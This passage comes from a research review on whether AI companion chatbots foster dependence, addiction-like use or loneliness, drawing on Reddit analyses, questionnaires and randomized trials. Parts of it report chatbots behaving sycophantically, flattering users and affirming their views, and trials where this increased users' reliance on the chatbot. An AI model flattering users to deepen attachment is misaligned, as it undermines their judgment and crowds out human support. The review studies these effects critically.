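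The evidence about lasting changes is better. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compiled 30 cases in which a company altered, restricted or closed a companion, such as Replika's removal of erotic roleplay. For 19 of them, the researchers used classifiers to measure the daily share of Reddit posts expressing anxiety, stress and other kinds of distress. They then estimated how much each share jumped on the day of the change, adjusting for its earlier trend and for changes on unrelated forums, including one about films.

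In an average case, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10.1%, stress by 5.8% and suicidal thoughts by 11.5%. These relative increases are modest. If 5% of posts had expressed anxiety before, about 5.5% would do so afterwards. The estimate for suicidal thoughts is uncertain, as its 95% interval includes no change. The odds that a post expressed stress then fell by about 0.4% a day relative to the earlier trend. The increase in expressed suicidal thoughts was larger when a change removed something that sustained the relationship, such as a particular model or romantic roleplay.

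The sample probably overstates the effect of a typical product change. Do and colleagues included a change only if users lost the companion completely or there was a documented negative reaction to it. They also measured forums rather than individuals, so some of the increase could come from upset people who hadn't posted before.

This distress may be grief rather than withdrawal. A person in withdrawal misses an activity and gets relief from doing it again, whereas a grieving person misses someone in particular and won't be satisfied by a replacement. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a study in which Replika users said how they would feel about losing their companion and other things they liked, including apps, cars and game characters. They didn't expect to be much more disappointed about losing the companion, but they expected to mourn it more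 than anything else they were asked about except a pet.

A case in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) also looks more like grief. A user who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with one companion over more than a year felt rejected and bereaved after an update made it colder, and then left altogether. Someone who craved chatbot conversation in general would have had a reason to stay or find another bot, as a few of the Drexel teenagers tried to do.

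Reviewers interpret such reactions differently. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* compares users' response to Replika's change with withdrawal, but grants that it may not be clinically diagnosable. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* suggests that distress may be an expected response to suddenly losing a source of support, and partly a matter of consumer protection. The second interpretation seems safer when the change is permanent. Short outages would be a better test of withdrawal, because the companion comes back unchanged and users have less to grieve. Researchers could test it better still by asking users to stop for a week and record their mood each day before and during the break.

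### What a questionnaire score means

Questionnaires avoid one weakness of Reddit posts because everyone answers the same questions. *Is generative artificial intelligence becoming addictive?* lists several new questionnaires, including the Dependence on Artificial Intelligence scale, which covers emotional reliance and maladaptive use among undergraduates.

To build a scale like this, researchers usually start by writing statements that a dependent person should agree with, such as "I feel uneasy when I can't use AI." Experts remove the unclear statements, and a few hundred students rate how far they agree with the rest, perhaps from 1 to 5. Factor analysis then finds groups of statements whose ratings rise and fall together. If the statements about emotional reliance formed one group and those about maladaptive use another, the scale could have a separate score for each. Statements that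 fit neither group would be dropped.

Next they check whether the statements in a group are consistent, often with a statistic called Cronbach's alpha. For k statements with an average correlation of r between them, its standardised form is:

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Five statements with an average correlation of 0.5 give an alpha of 2.5 / 3, or 0.83, which researchers generally consider good. But five statements about enjoying AI could score just as well, because alpha measures how closely the answers agree with one another, whatever the statements are about.

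To test whether the scale measures a real problem, researchers compare its scores with other measures. Shen and colleagues cite a study in which chatbot dependence correlated moderately with dependence on the internet and on smartphones. One would expect this correlation if the scale measured a real problem, but also if some people simply worry more about all their technology.

A high score still isn't a diagnosis. To set a meaningful cut-off, clinicians would have to interview high and low scorers without knowing their scores and decide which of them had a disorder, which is difficult when no diagnostic manual defines it. And if the disorder were rare, false alarms could outnumber real cases, as they could in OpenAI's estimate of attachment.

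The wider literature is not much help yet. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use, most of them surveys taken at a single point in time. More than half sampled college or university students. Some researchers treat dependence and addiction as synonyms, while others distinguish them, and one study of "problematic use" was about plagiarism and cheating. In the review, addiction-like or compulsive use was consistently associated with depression, loneliness and social anxiety, but a one-off survey can't show whether loneliness led to the chatbot use or resulted from it. Results from students who rely on ChatGPT for coursework also may not apply to companion users.

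### The case against calling it addiction

*People Are Not Becoming "AIholic"* (Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux, 2025) challenges the idea of AI addiction. According to Shen and colleagues, the paper reviewed earlier work on "ChatGPT addiction" and found too little evidence that users suffer negative consequences or functional impairment, meaning real damage to their ability to work, study or look after themselves.

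This matters because most of the other criteria also fit harmless enthusiasms. Someone newly in love may think about one person all day, feel wretched when apart, neglect old friends and break a resolution not to text. Researchers who look for matches to Griffiths's list will probably find some in any absorbing activity. In the Drexel study, Namvarpour and colleagues acknowledge other scholars' warnings that existing scales come from models of substance abuse, and that heavy engagement isn't harmful unless it causes distress or impairment.

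The addiction label could also direct help at the wrong problem. Many of the Drexel teenagers said they used Character.AI to cope with distress or loneliness, and some lost interest once they had company. Their chatbot habit may have been a symptom of another problem. Treating it as the disorder could take away a source of comfort without easing their loneliness, and could add to the shame that many companion users already feel.

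It is not even clear what people are supposedly addicted to. *The role of artificial intelligence in general, and large language models specifically* critically discusses the term "ChatGPT addiction" and describes AI as a general-purpose technology built into many products. Psychologists similarly argued about whether people become addicted to the internet itself or to particular activities on it, such as gaming. Someone in love with a fictional character may not have the same problem as someone who can't stop asking ChatGPT about history.

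Shen and colleagues partly accept this last point. They reply that their entries do contain the evidence of impairment that critics said was missing, including accounts of people who neglected essential tasks and repeatedly tried to quit. They agree that researchers should avoid treating everyday behaviour as illness, but argue that leaving real problems undiagnosed hurts people too. They also point to gaming disorder, where researchers still dispute the formal diagnosis but agree that some players come to serious harm.

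The reply rebuts the view that nobody is harmed, but it doesn't establish the distinct disorder that Shen and colleagues claim. The Reddit posts are unverified, and few would let a clinician separate the effects of the chatbot from those of depression or a miserable job. The critics reasonably ask for evidence of functional impairment, which the posts can only partly provide.

### Which criteria are supported?

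The three standards overlap enough to compare them line by line, with percentages from people who had already identified a problem.

| Griffiths | DSM-5 (gaming) | ICD-11 (gaming) | Shen and colleagues, 197 entries | Namvarpour and colleagues, 318 posts | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salience | Preoccupation | Increasing priority | 55.3% | Obsessive use 9.4% | Supported |
| Relapse | Loss of control | Impaired control | 22.8% | 4.7% | Supported |
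| Conflict | Loss of interests; functional loss | Increasing priority; negative consequences | 32.0% | Puts it before everything else 12.6%; gives up hobbies 5.0% | Supported, but severity untested |
| No separate component | Continuing despite known problems | Continuing despite negative consequences | Not coded separately | Frustrated by use they can't stop 18.9% | Supported |
| Mood modification | Escape | None | 14.2% | 4.1% | Supported, but common in harmless use |
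| Withdrawal | Withdrawal symptoms | None | 19.3% | Upset by updates 6.9%; thinks about it after quitting 1.6% | Weakly supported, since it may be grief |
| Tolerance | Tolerance | None | Not observed | Increase in use 1.6% | Weakly supported |
| None | Deceiving others | None | Not coded | Shame, often with hiding 5.7% | Weakly supported |
| None | Five criteria within 12 months | Typically 12 months | Not measured | Not measured | Untested |

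The best-supported criteria are close to ICD-11's three features of gaming disorder, while the least supported, tolerance and withdrawal, come from the study of drugs. If doctors applied the ICD-11 description to companion use, some of the people in these studies would probably fit it. To find out how many, researchers would need to recruit heavy users whether or not they had complained, interview them more than once over a year, and check their answers against other evidence, such as school attendance.

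They would also need to study general assistants separately. The Drexel posts are all about Character.AI, and about 90% of the posts analysed in *Frictionless Love* came from the Replika and Character.AI forums. People who confide in ChatGPT may well have the same difficulties, but there is much less evidence about these users.

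## Does the way a chatbot behaves cause dependence?

Randomised trials indicate that a warmer chatbot makes people modestly more attached to it and more interested in future AI companionship. No trial has yet shown that a chatbot's behaviour makes people unable to cut back, and most could not have shown this because the researchers paid people to keep talking to the chatbot.

### Why correlations can't settle it

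Heavy users of chatbots tend to be lonelier and more dependent on them than light users. The chatbot may make people dependent, or lonely or anxious people may seek out chatbots and use them for longer. Or something else, such as losing a job, may leave a person both lonely and with more free time.

Users also influence how their chatbot behaves. Someone who wants a boyfriend will probably choose Replika over ChatGPT and set the character to romantic partner, so when Manoli and colleagues found that Replika users loved their chatbot far more than ChatGPT users did, they were comparing different people as well as different products. Users have this influence even within a single product. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that chatbots mirror the emotional tone of a user's messages. An affectionate user therefore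 gets an affectionate chatbot, and chat logs would show affection on both sides whichever started it.

Following people over time helps only a little. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a year-long study in which loneliness seemed to lead to chatbot use, and chatbot use to loneliness. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and followed up about a year later. Only 439 replied, of whom 108, about a quarter, had stopped using chatbots. The 743 who didn't reply may have been quite different, and the statistical correction for this depends on assumptions about why people drop out.

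Randomisation avoids the problem. If chance decides who gets a warm chatbot and who gets a cold one, lonely people are equally likely to get either, so any later difference between the groups beyond what chance would produce comes from the chatbot. To test the effect of a chatbot's behaviour, researchers have to give everybody a chatbot and randomise only how it behaves. Giving a chatbot to some people and none to others tests the effect of using one.

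### One chatbot at five levels of warmth

Kirk and colleagues did this with the 2,028 UK adults whose earlier use of AI they had surveyed. They wanted versions of the language model Llama-3.1-70B that differed in relationship-seeking behaviour and little else, so they used a steering vector. They didn't instruct the model to be friendly or formal because users can undo such instructions by asking for a different manner.

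A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer alters the numbers, and the model uses the final ones to choose the next word. A steering vector is one more list of numbers, which researchers add to the model's own at a chosen layer:

h′ = h + λv

Here h stands for the model's numbers at that layer, v for the steering vector, and λ for how much of the vector to add. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual. A positive λ makes it warmer, and a negative λ subtracts the vector and makes it colder.

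To find v, Kirk and colleagues assembled thousands of example conversations, each with two possible replies. One reply encouraged a bond, for instance through humour, simulated emotion, self-disclosure or claims of lived experience, and the other was emotionally distant. They then trained v so that adding it made the first kind of reply more likely and subtracting it made the second kind more likely.

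The method worked well in tests. In a preliminary study, 297 people rated the chatbot as more relationship-seeking at higher values of λ and noticed little loss of coherence. When simulated users asked the chatbot to change its manner halfway through a conversation, models following written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point. But raising λ also made the model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with and flatter users. Its sycophancy score rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range than the trial used. Some of the effects of "warmth" in this trial may therefore come from the chatbot agreeing with users.

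The trial randomly assigned each participant to one of five settings (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1), with about 400 people at each. It also randomized whether they discussed personal and emotional matters or UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Every weekday for four weeks, participants talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes and then rated how likeable, engaging and helpful it was. On Fridays they also rated their agreement with "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week", the trial's measure of separation distress. Before and after the month, they completed questionnaires on depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social contact, and rated how likely they were to seek AI companionship in future. Of those who had at least one conversation, 91% reached the final session.

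### What warmth changed

The main comparison is between the two warm settings and the two cold ones.

| Outcome | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| Engaging, rated after each conversation | +7.40 points out of 100 |
| Likeable, rated after each conversation | +5.44 |
| Helpful, rated after each conversation | +0.22 (not significant) |
| Feeling connected and understood, rated weekly | +10.34 |
| Separation distress, rated weekly | +6.04 |
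| Relying on the chatbot for advice and problems, rated weekly | +2.71 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship, rated at the end | +5.83 |
| Emotional health at the end | 0.00 standard deviations (not significant) |
| Social health at the end | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

In the first session, people found the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Kirk and colleagues explain that ratings of the warm chatbots fell by 0.17 points a session, or about 3 points over the month, as the novelty wore off. Ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19 points a session, or nearly 4 points over the month, so at least half of the narrowing came from people growing to enjoy the cold chatbots.

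Attachment didn't fade in the same way. Separation distress rose by about 2 points a week, averaged across all settings, and slightly faster with warmer chatbots. People felt less understood over the weeks, especially with the warm chatbots, so growing closeness probably doesn't explain the distress.

Enjoyment, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a warmth level of λ = 0.5, slightly warmer than the typical chatbot released in 2025, and people liked the warmest version less. Kirk and colleagues note that this differs from drug dependence, which usually deepens as the dose increases.

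The topic of conversation mattered at least as much as the chatbot's manner on some of these measures. People who talked about emotional matters scored 8.61 points higher on reliance on the chatbot and 7.50 points higher on desire for future AI companionship than people who talked about policy. A company could therefore make its chatbot more formal and still have many attached users, if they talked to it about their troubles every day. Memory of earlier conversations made little difference to attachment.

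Kirk and colleagues also tried to measure attachment through behaviour. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them choose between saying goodbye to the chatbot and finishing at once. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, but 44% did it. The warm and cold groups did not differ significantly overall, partly because people with the coldest version also said goodbye at a high rate. Participants who said goodbye had reported much more separation distress (65.6 against 35.9), which suggests that answers to the Friday question reflected real attachment, though they might also have reflected politeness.

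Four weeks with a warm chatbot did not improve people's health on average. The estimates rule out a difference of more than about a tenth of a standard deviation in either direction. Warm chatbots slightly improved people's mood right after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month. Emotional conversations left people's emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than policy debates did, which is roughly a drop of two places from the middle of a group of 100. All these figures compare one kind of chatbot use with another, so they don't show whether people would have been better off with no chatbot.

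### Wanting more while liking less

Kirk and colleagues looked for Robinson and Berridge's split between wanting and liking in individual participants. They fitted two trend lines for each person, one for liking, based on daily ratings of how likeable and engaging the chatbot was, and one for wanting, based on weekly separation distress. They then sorted participants by whether each line rose or fell.

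| | Separation distress rose | Separation distress fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The 23.0% who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less fit what Kirk and colleagues call a dependency profile. This percentage covers the whole trial, including people with cold chatbots. To show how much warmth contributed, they calculated a number needed to harm, a figure that epidemiologists use for how many people have to be exposed to something for one more person to be affected:

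Number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with a warm chatbot − risk with a cold one)

The result was 23, so the two risks differ by 1/23, or about 4.3 percentage points. Combined with the reported odds ratio of 1.28, this implies that roughly 21% of people with a cold chatbot and 25% of those with a warm one fitted the profile.

Real AI companions are usually both warm and personal. Kirk and colleagues compared people who had emotional conversations with a warm chatbot with people who debated policy with a cold one. Roughly 27% of the first group fit the profile, compared with 18% of the second, giving a number needed to harm of 11. But even in this comparison, two-thirds of the people who fit the profile with the warm, personal chatbot would probably have fit it with the cold one.

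### How much the profile shows

The profile's name is stronger than its components justify. Sadness that something has ended is a proxy for wanting it, and many people feel the same at the end of a holiday. It is also very different from compulsive use. Participants were paid to follow a set schedule, so none of them had the chance to try to cut back and fail. The amount people would need to be paid to give something up might be a better measure of wanting it. *Generative AI Use and Loneliness*, the registration of a large French trial, lists this amount as an outcome, for giving up personal use of AI for a week.

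Another problem is that the distress rose mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Each person gave only four Friday ratings, so a jump in the last one could produce an upward trend even if the first three were flat. This looks more like a reaction to the coming loss of access than a craving that grows with each session.

Chance must also account for some of the 23.0%. The main analysis used only the direction of each line, so it treated someone whose liking dropped by a fraction of a point the same as someone who had come to dislike the chatbot. If everyone's ratings had varied at random, with no overall trend, about a quarter of participants would have been in each of the four cells.

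The 23.0% looks even less remarkable given the actual trends. Distress rose for 68.2% of people and liking fell for 41.1%. If these changes had been unrelated, about 28% of people (0.682 × 0.411) would have fitted the dependency profile. Fewer did, so wanting and liking tended to rise and fall together. The total therefore gives no reason to think that chatbots are especially likely to separate wanting from liking.

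The difference between the warm and cold groups is better evidence, because random fluctuations should affect both equally, but the estimate is imprecise. Kirk and colleagues got a p-value of 0.025 on a one-sided test, which counts only a difference in the predicted direction. That implies a 95% range from about zero to 9 percentage points. The range for warmth and emotional talk combined is roughly 3 to 15 points, which is more convincing. Fading novelty could explain much of either difference, because the warm chatbots began with higher ratings and so had further to fall, while the cold ones' ratings were rising.

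It is also unclear how much repeated use matters. Kirk and colleagues ran a second study in which 1,506 other people talked to the chatbot once. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single session. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies, and people who sign up to talk to an AI every weekday for a month may well have liked AI more to begin with.

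These objections weaken the averages less than the profiles. The study assigned chatbots at random, with about 800 people in each group, and the people given a warm chatbot ended up more attached and more interested in AI companionship. The differences were small, about 6 points out of 100, but participants used the chatbot for only five to ten minutes a day and hadn't chosen it themselves.

### The OpenAI and MIT trial

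An earlier trial gives less support to the idea that a chatbot's manner matters. Fang and colleagues, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice, or an engaging voice with more expressive intonation and wording. They also randomly assigned each person to talk about anything they liked, answer a daily personal prompt, such as what they were most grateful for, or discuss a daily impersonal one. All nine resulting groups used the chatbot.

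At the end, participants completed scales for loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence and problematic use. The problematic use scale covers excessive and compulsive use with harmful consequences, so it comes closer to measuring compulsive use than anything in the British trial.

In the first version of their paper, Fang and colleagues reported that among people who used ChatGPT for the same amount of time, both voices were associated with less dependence and problematic use than text was. They also reported that personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness but less dependence than open-ended ones. In a revised abstract, they report no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

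The revised conclusion is safer, because adjusting for time can undo the randomisation. People with the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, and people with text averaged 4.4. Holding the time at six minutes therefore compares an ordinary user of the engaging voice with an unusually keen user of text. If keen users are more prone to dependence, the voice will appear to protect people even if it has no effect. The adjustment also hides any harm the engaging voice does by keeping people talking longer.

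But a null result here is weak evidence that behaviour doesn't matter. Phang and colleagues, who describe the same trial, report that participants first completed the dependence and problematic-use scales at the end of week one, so the analysis treats any effect in that week as part of the starting point. Scores then averaged 1.45 for dependence and 1.20 for problematic use, on scales that start at 1. With so little dependence, differences between the groups would have been hard to detect. Comparing voice with text also changes the medium as well as the chatbot's behaviour. Comparing the engaging voice with the neutral one would be a cleaner test.

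Participants in the trial could talk for longer than five minutes if they wished, and their daily averages ranged from 1 minute to nearly 28. The clearest pattern was that those who talked longer finished the month lonelier, less sociable and more dependent, with more problematic use, even after Fang and colleagues adjusted for their earlier scores. But participants chose how long to talk, and someone becoming attached to ChatGPT would talk to it more, so dependence could have caused the longer use. Adjusting for earlier scores wouldn't account for a participant who became lonely after a breakup in week two and then turned to the chatbot.

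### Agreement without the warmth

The British steering vector increased warmth and sycophancy together, but *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that varied only sycophancy. The researchers assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. The three chatbots had the same instructions on tone and style but differed in whether they affirmed the user's views. People in the chatbot groups discussed personal matters with their chatbot every other day for three weeks.

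By the end of the study, people who used the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. The gap between the two was 0.37 points narrower, on a seven-point scale, than for people who used the neutral chatbot. The sycophantic chatbot's users also reported slightly less satisfaction with their social interactions (5.51 against 5.70), although they spent no less time with other people. The chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations, so people were not responding to a sense of shared history.

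These results make it more plausible that a chatbot's behaviour can cause reliance, and that agreement accounts for part of what was attributed to warmth in the British trial. But Ibrahim and colleagues measured a preference, and somebody can prefer a chatbot's advice yet give it up easily, as the invented commuter Piotr did when his phone broke.

### Real companion apps

Llama with a steering vector and ChatGPT with a daily prompt are not much like an app that someone has chosen, customised and perhaps paid for. Guingrich and Graziano (2025) tested a real companion app in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. They assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika or play New York Times word games for at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days. They found no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. The Replika group did report a stronger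 wish for company or support after one week and after two, but the difference had disappeared by the end.

Four weeks later, Guingrich and Graziano asked whether people had carried on with their assigned activity. They had predicted that Replika would be no more habit-forming than the games, and *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reports that the games were more habit-forming. This counts against the idea that a companion app hooks most people who try it. But the comparison was demanding, because games such as Wordle bring players back with a new puzzle every day. Only about 130 people answered the follow-up, and they had joined a paid study without necessarily wanting a companion. If Replika is habit-forming for one lonely person in twenty, a trial of this size would probably not detect it.

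No one seems to have replicated the British trial with a real companion app as of late 2026. Studies of people who already use such apps are mostly observational. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) comes closer to a causal test with a quasi-experiment on Reddit posts by Replika users, but these people had chosen Replika themselves. Fréget, Reshef and Senik randomly assigned people in France to have a daily personal conversation with an AI tool of their choice or to carry on as usual (*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*). This tests the effect of using an AI tool, not the effect of how the tool behaves.

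*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Of the 306 people in the two-week group, 214 finished the study with no known lapse, for a bonus of $80. The two-week group's emotional state did not differ significantly from the one-day group's, so there was no sign of withdrawal on average. Problematic use two weeks after the break did not differ significantly either.

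This is reassuring about ordinary use of ChatGPT, but it provides little evidence about companionship, since 84% of the participants used it mostly for productivity. Zhao and colleagues also accepted only people who were willing to stop for $40 a week, which would have excluded many who found the idea of stopping unbearable.

For a more direct test, researchers could randomly give people who already use a companion app a warmer or cooler version for two months, then ask everyone to halve their use and record who managed it. Participants would need to know beforehand that their companion's manner might change, because some Replika users have grieved over such a change.

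## Do users benefit from companions, and do they endorse their use?

Talking to a companion often makes people feel better for a while. Studies lasting weeks or months have mostly found no lasting drop in loneliness, and a few have found a small rise. Many users still value their companions. It is unclear how many would approve of their own use after informed reflection, because most of the evidence comes from ratings given on the spot, protests, and complaints by people trying to quit.

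### Comfort in the short term

The strongest experimental evidence that companions benefit users comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), in which De Freitas and colleagues report six studies. They first looked for signs of loneliness in real conversations on a companion app and in reviews of several such apps. They then measured people's loneliness before and after talking to a companion, in a single session and over a week. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, the companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, writing in a journal or talking to a task-based assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger.

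People asked about loneliness before a conversation may guess what the researchers hope to find, so De Freitas and colleagues ran a final study that asked about it only afterward. They still found the effect. To find out why companions help, they also compared one with an assistant that showed no empathy and with a simpler bot that could only do basic tasks. Feeling heard seemed to matter most. Participants tended to underestimate how much the companion would help, so high expectations probably don't explain the result.

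In the week-long study, the largest drop in loneliness came on the first day. Each conversation can also bring temporary relief without making a person less lonely over time, much as a painkiller can work every evening and leave the next day's pain unchanged. To find out whether companions make people less lonely in general, researchers have to ask them how lonely they feel at other times, not only after a conversation.

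Users often describe benefits beyond a better mood. *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner* describes research by Skjuve and colleagues, who followed users of a social chatbot and found growing trust, increasing self-disclosure and a sense of being known. A companion is also available at 3 a.m. and, as far as the user can tell, doesn't judge. In a survey of 1,060 teenagers cited in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, 12% had used companions for emotional or mental health support.

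Some users say they have nowhere else to turn. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. Among the users who relied on it most, some wrote that years of therapy had never fixed their problem or that their family wouldn't help. In about a quarter of the patterns of moderate or severe reliance, the users' other sources of support had collapsed. In most of the rest, users had some support and the chatbot filled the gaps. These are users' own accounts, and somebody who has come to prefer the chatbot may dismiss the alternatives too quickly.

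Lonely people might benefit most. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large study of Japanese adults in which companion use was associated with higher well-being, especially among the very lonely. This is only a correlation, and most of the American studies found the opposite one.

### A stranger, a bot or a diary

UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes the clearest test of whether the relief lasts, run by Li, Dunn and colleagues. They recruited 296 students in their first semester at university, when many have left their old friends and haven't yet made new ones. They randomly assigned each student to spend two weeks texting a fellow student chosen at random, chatting with a supportive bot called Sam, or writing one sentence a day in a diary. The students filled in the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a standard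 questionnaire, before the study and on day 15.

404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a fellow student, and by about 2% both among those who texted a chatbot called Sam and among those who wrote in a diary. Students felt less negative after talking to Sam than after writing in the diary, but by the end the two groups were equally lonely. The amount of conversation doesn't explain why texting a student helped more than texting Sam, since both groups exchanged eight to ten messages a day.

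The researchers analysed the messages and found that Sam expressed more care and understanding than the human partners did. But students expressed much less empathy towards Sam than towards each other, and Li suggests that people need to give support as well as receive it. If so, Replika might do better than Sam, since some of its users feel responsible for their character's happiness.

The human partners had an advantage in this comparison. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, notes that the pairs met briefly in person before they started texting. They were also at the same university, so one could invite the other to a party. This makes it harder to tell what about human company helped, but it doesn't explain why Sam did no better than a diary.

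The students weren't very lonely to begin with, which left less room for improvement, although those who texted a partner did improve. With only about 100 students in each group, the trial could also have missed a small benefit from the bot. Sam ran on GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, and the students hadn't chosen Sam or designed its character. The trial is a fair test of giving ordinary students a friendly chatbot, but it is weaker evidence about people who seek out a companion and spend months with it. Dunn thinks companions might help more isolated people, such as some older adults.

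*Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a four-week French trial of more than 12,000 adults, probably the one by Fréget, Reshef and Senik. Talking to a chatbot seemed to leave people feeling better about the conversation but possibly lonelier. Kirk and colleagues compared warm chatbots with cold ones over a month and found no difference in people's emotional health.

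### A year of ordinary use

Trials rarely last long enough to show how a habit affects someone's social life. Folk and Dunn's *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia four times over a year. It tested whether a rise in someone's social use of chatbots predicted a later rise in loneliness, and whether a rise in loneliness predicted more chatbot use.

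Folk and Dunn found that whether chatbot use predicted later loneliness depended on how they measured loneliness. On a single question about emotional isolation, more chatbot use predicted more loneliness later. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, it didn't, but people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more. Chatbots may affect a passing feeling of isolation without changing someone's relationships, or relationships may change too slowly for surveys three months apart to pick up. The result on the single question could also be a fluke, which is more likely in exploratory analyses like these, so Folk and Dunn urge caution.

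Folk told 404 Media that the effects were small in both directions. He avoided calling the pattern a spiral, since something else in a person's life could increase both loneliness and chatbot use, but he compared chatbots to "social junk food". The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* makes a similar comparison. The comparison suggests that chatbots are pleasant and then leave people worse off, which is a stronger claim than the study can support.

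Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used the companion app Character.AI, and 237 of them also donated their chat histories. Only 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51.0% described their chatbot with words such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner". In the donated histories, 80% of sessions involved emotional or social support and 68% involved romantic roleplay.

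More intense use of chatbots in general went with higher well-being, but people who named companionship as their main reason for using them scored lower, with a coefficient of −0.48 (95% interval −0.70 to −0.25). If this is the difference between the two groups in standard deviations, as it appears to be, it is equivalent to dropping about 18 places from the middle of a group of 100 people. Among those who used chatbots for companionship, well-being was lower still for people who talked to them intensively or told them more about themselves.

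This gap is large, but it can't show that companions lower well-being, because people with smaller social networks were more likely to want companionship in the first place. Three of the six things the questionnaire covers are also loneliness, social support and belonging, so someone with few friends would score lower on well-being before ever opening the app. The study later appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour*, and Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) interpreted the result causally in its headline. Diyi Yang, one of the researchers, told Stanford (2026) that in many cases "people actually feel more lonely engaging with AI". That may be true, but a single survey can't distinguish this effect from lonely people using AI more.

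The same research group followed up Character.AI users about a year later and reported much smaller effects in *Living with AI Companions*. People who had used chatbots more intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and this continued use was associated with slightly lower well-being. The estimate for this path from initial use to well-being was −0.03. If it is causal, someone whose initial use was one standard deviation above average would rank about one place lower in well-being among 100 people. Most of the link between heavy use and low well-being seemed to come from spending less time with other people in person. But the researchers measured that time in the same survey as well-being, so they can't tell whether using chatbots reduced the time people spent with others or whether people who already spent little time with others used chatbots more.

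Other researchers have also found both benefits and harms. Petrova (2026), in *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections*, describes research in which users' mental health improved while their offline relationships may have suffered. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* (2026) summarises the quasi-experiment on Replika users' Reddit posts similarly. If both effects are real, a user could correctly report that their companion comforts them and still not notice the harm it does them.

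### Two weeks without ChatGPT

Zhao and colleagues studied what changes when people lose access to AI by assigning ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Software on the participants' computers blocked more than thirty assistants.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, or about four places in a ranking of 100 people. This group also saw more people in person and felt better supported by others. The gap in daily social contact widened over the two weeks. Two weeks after the break ended, the two-week group was still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations. However, only 442 of the 625 people answered that survey, and more had dropped out of the one-day group than the two-week group. The break itself had no significant effect on their broader psychological well-being.

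Most of the participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, so the study does not show that people would be less lonely without their AI companions. A fifth had never used AI socially, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. The participants seem to have become less lonely partly because they had to ask people for things. When Zhao and colleagues asked the two-week group how their social lives had changed, 7.7% of the answers mentioned turning to friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have got from AI. Others mentioned having more free time or being more present in conversation, and 42.3% reported little or no change.

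Someone who gave up a companion would lose a source of comfort as well as a reason to stay in. They might call a friend, or they might stay home and feel worse. The trial can't show which would be more common. It does suggest that AI can displace human contact even when users aren't attached to it, so making a chatbot less affectionate might not change this effect.

### Do users regret it?

Benefit and endorsement are separate, because a person can approve of something that does them no measurable good or disapprove of something that helps them.

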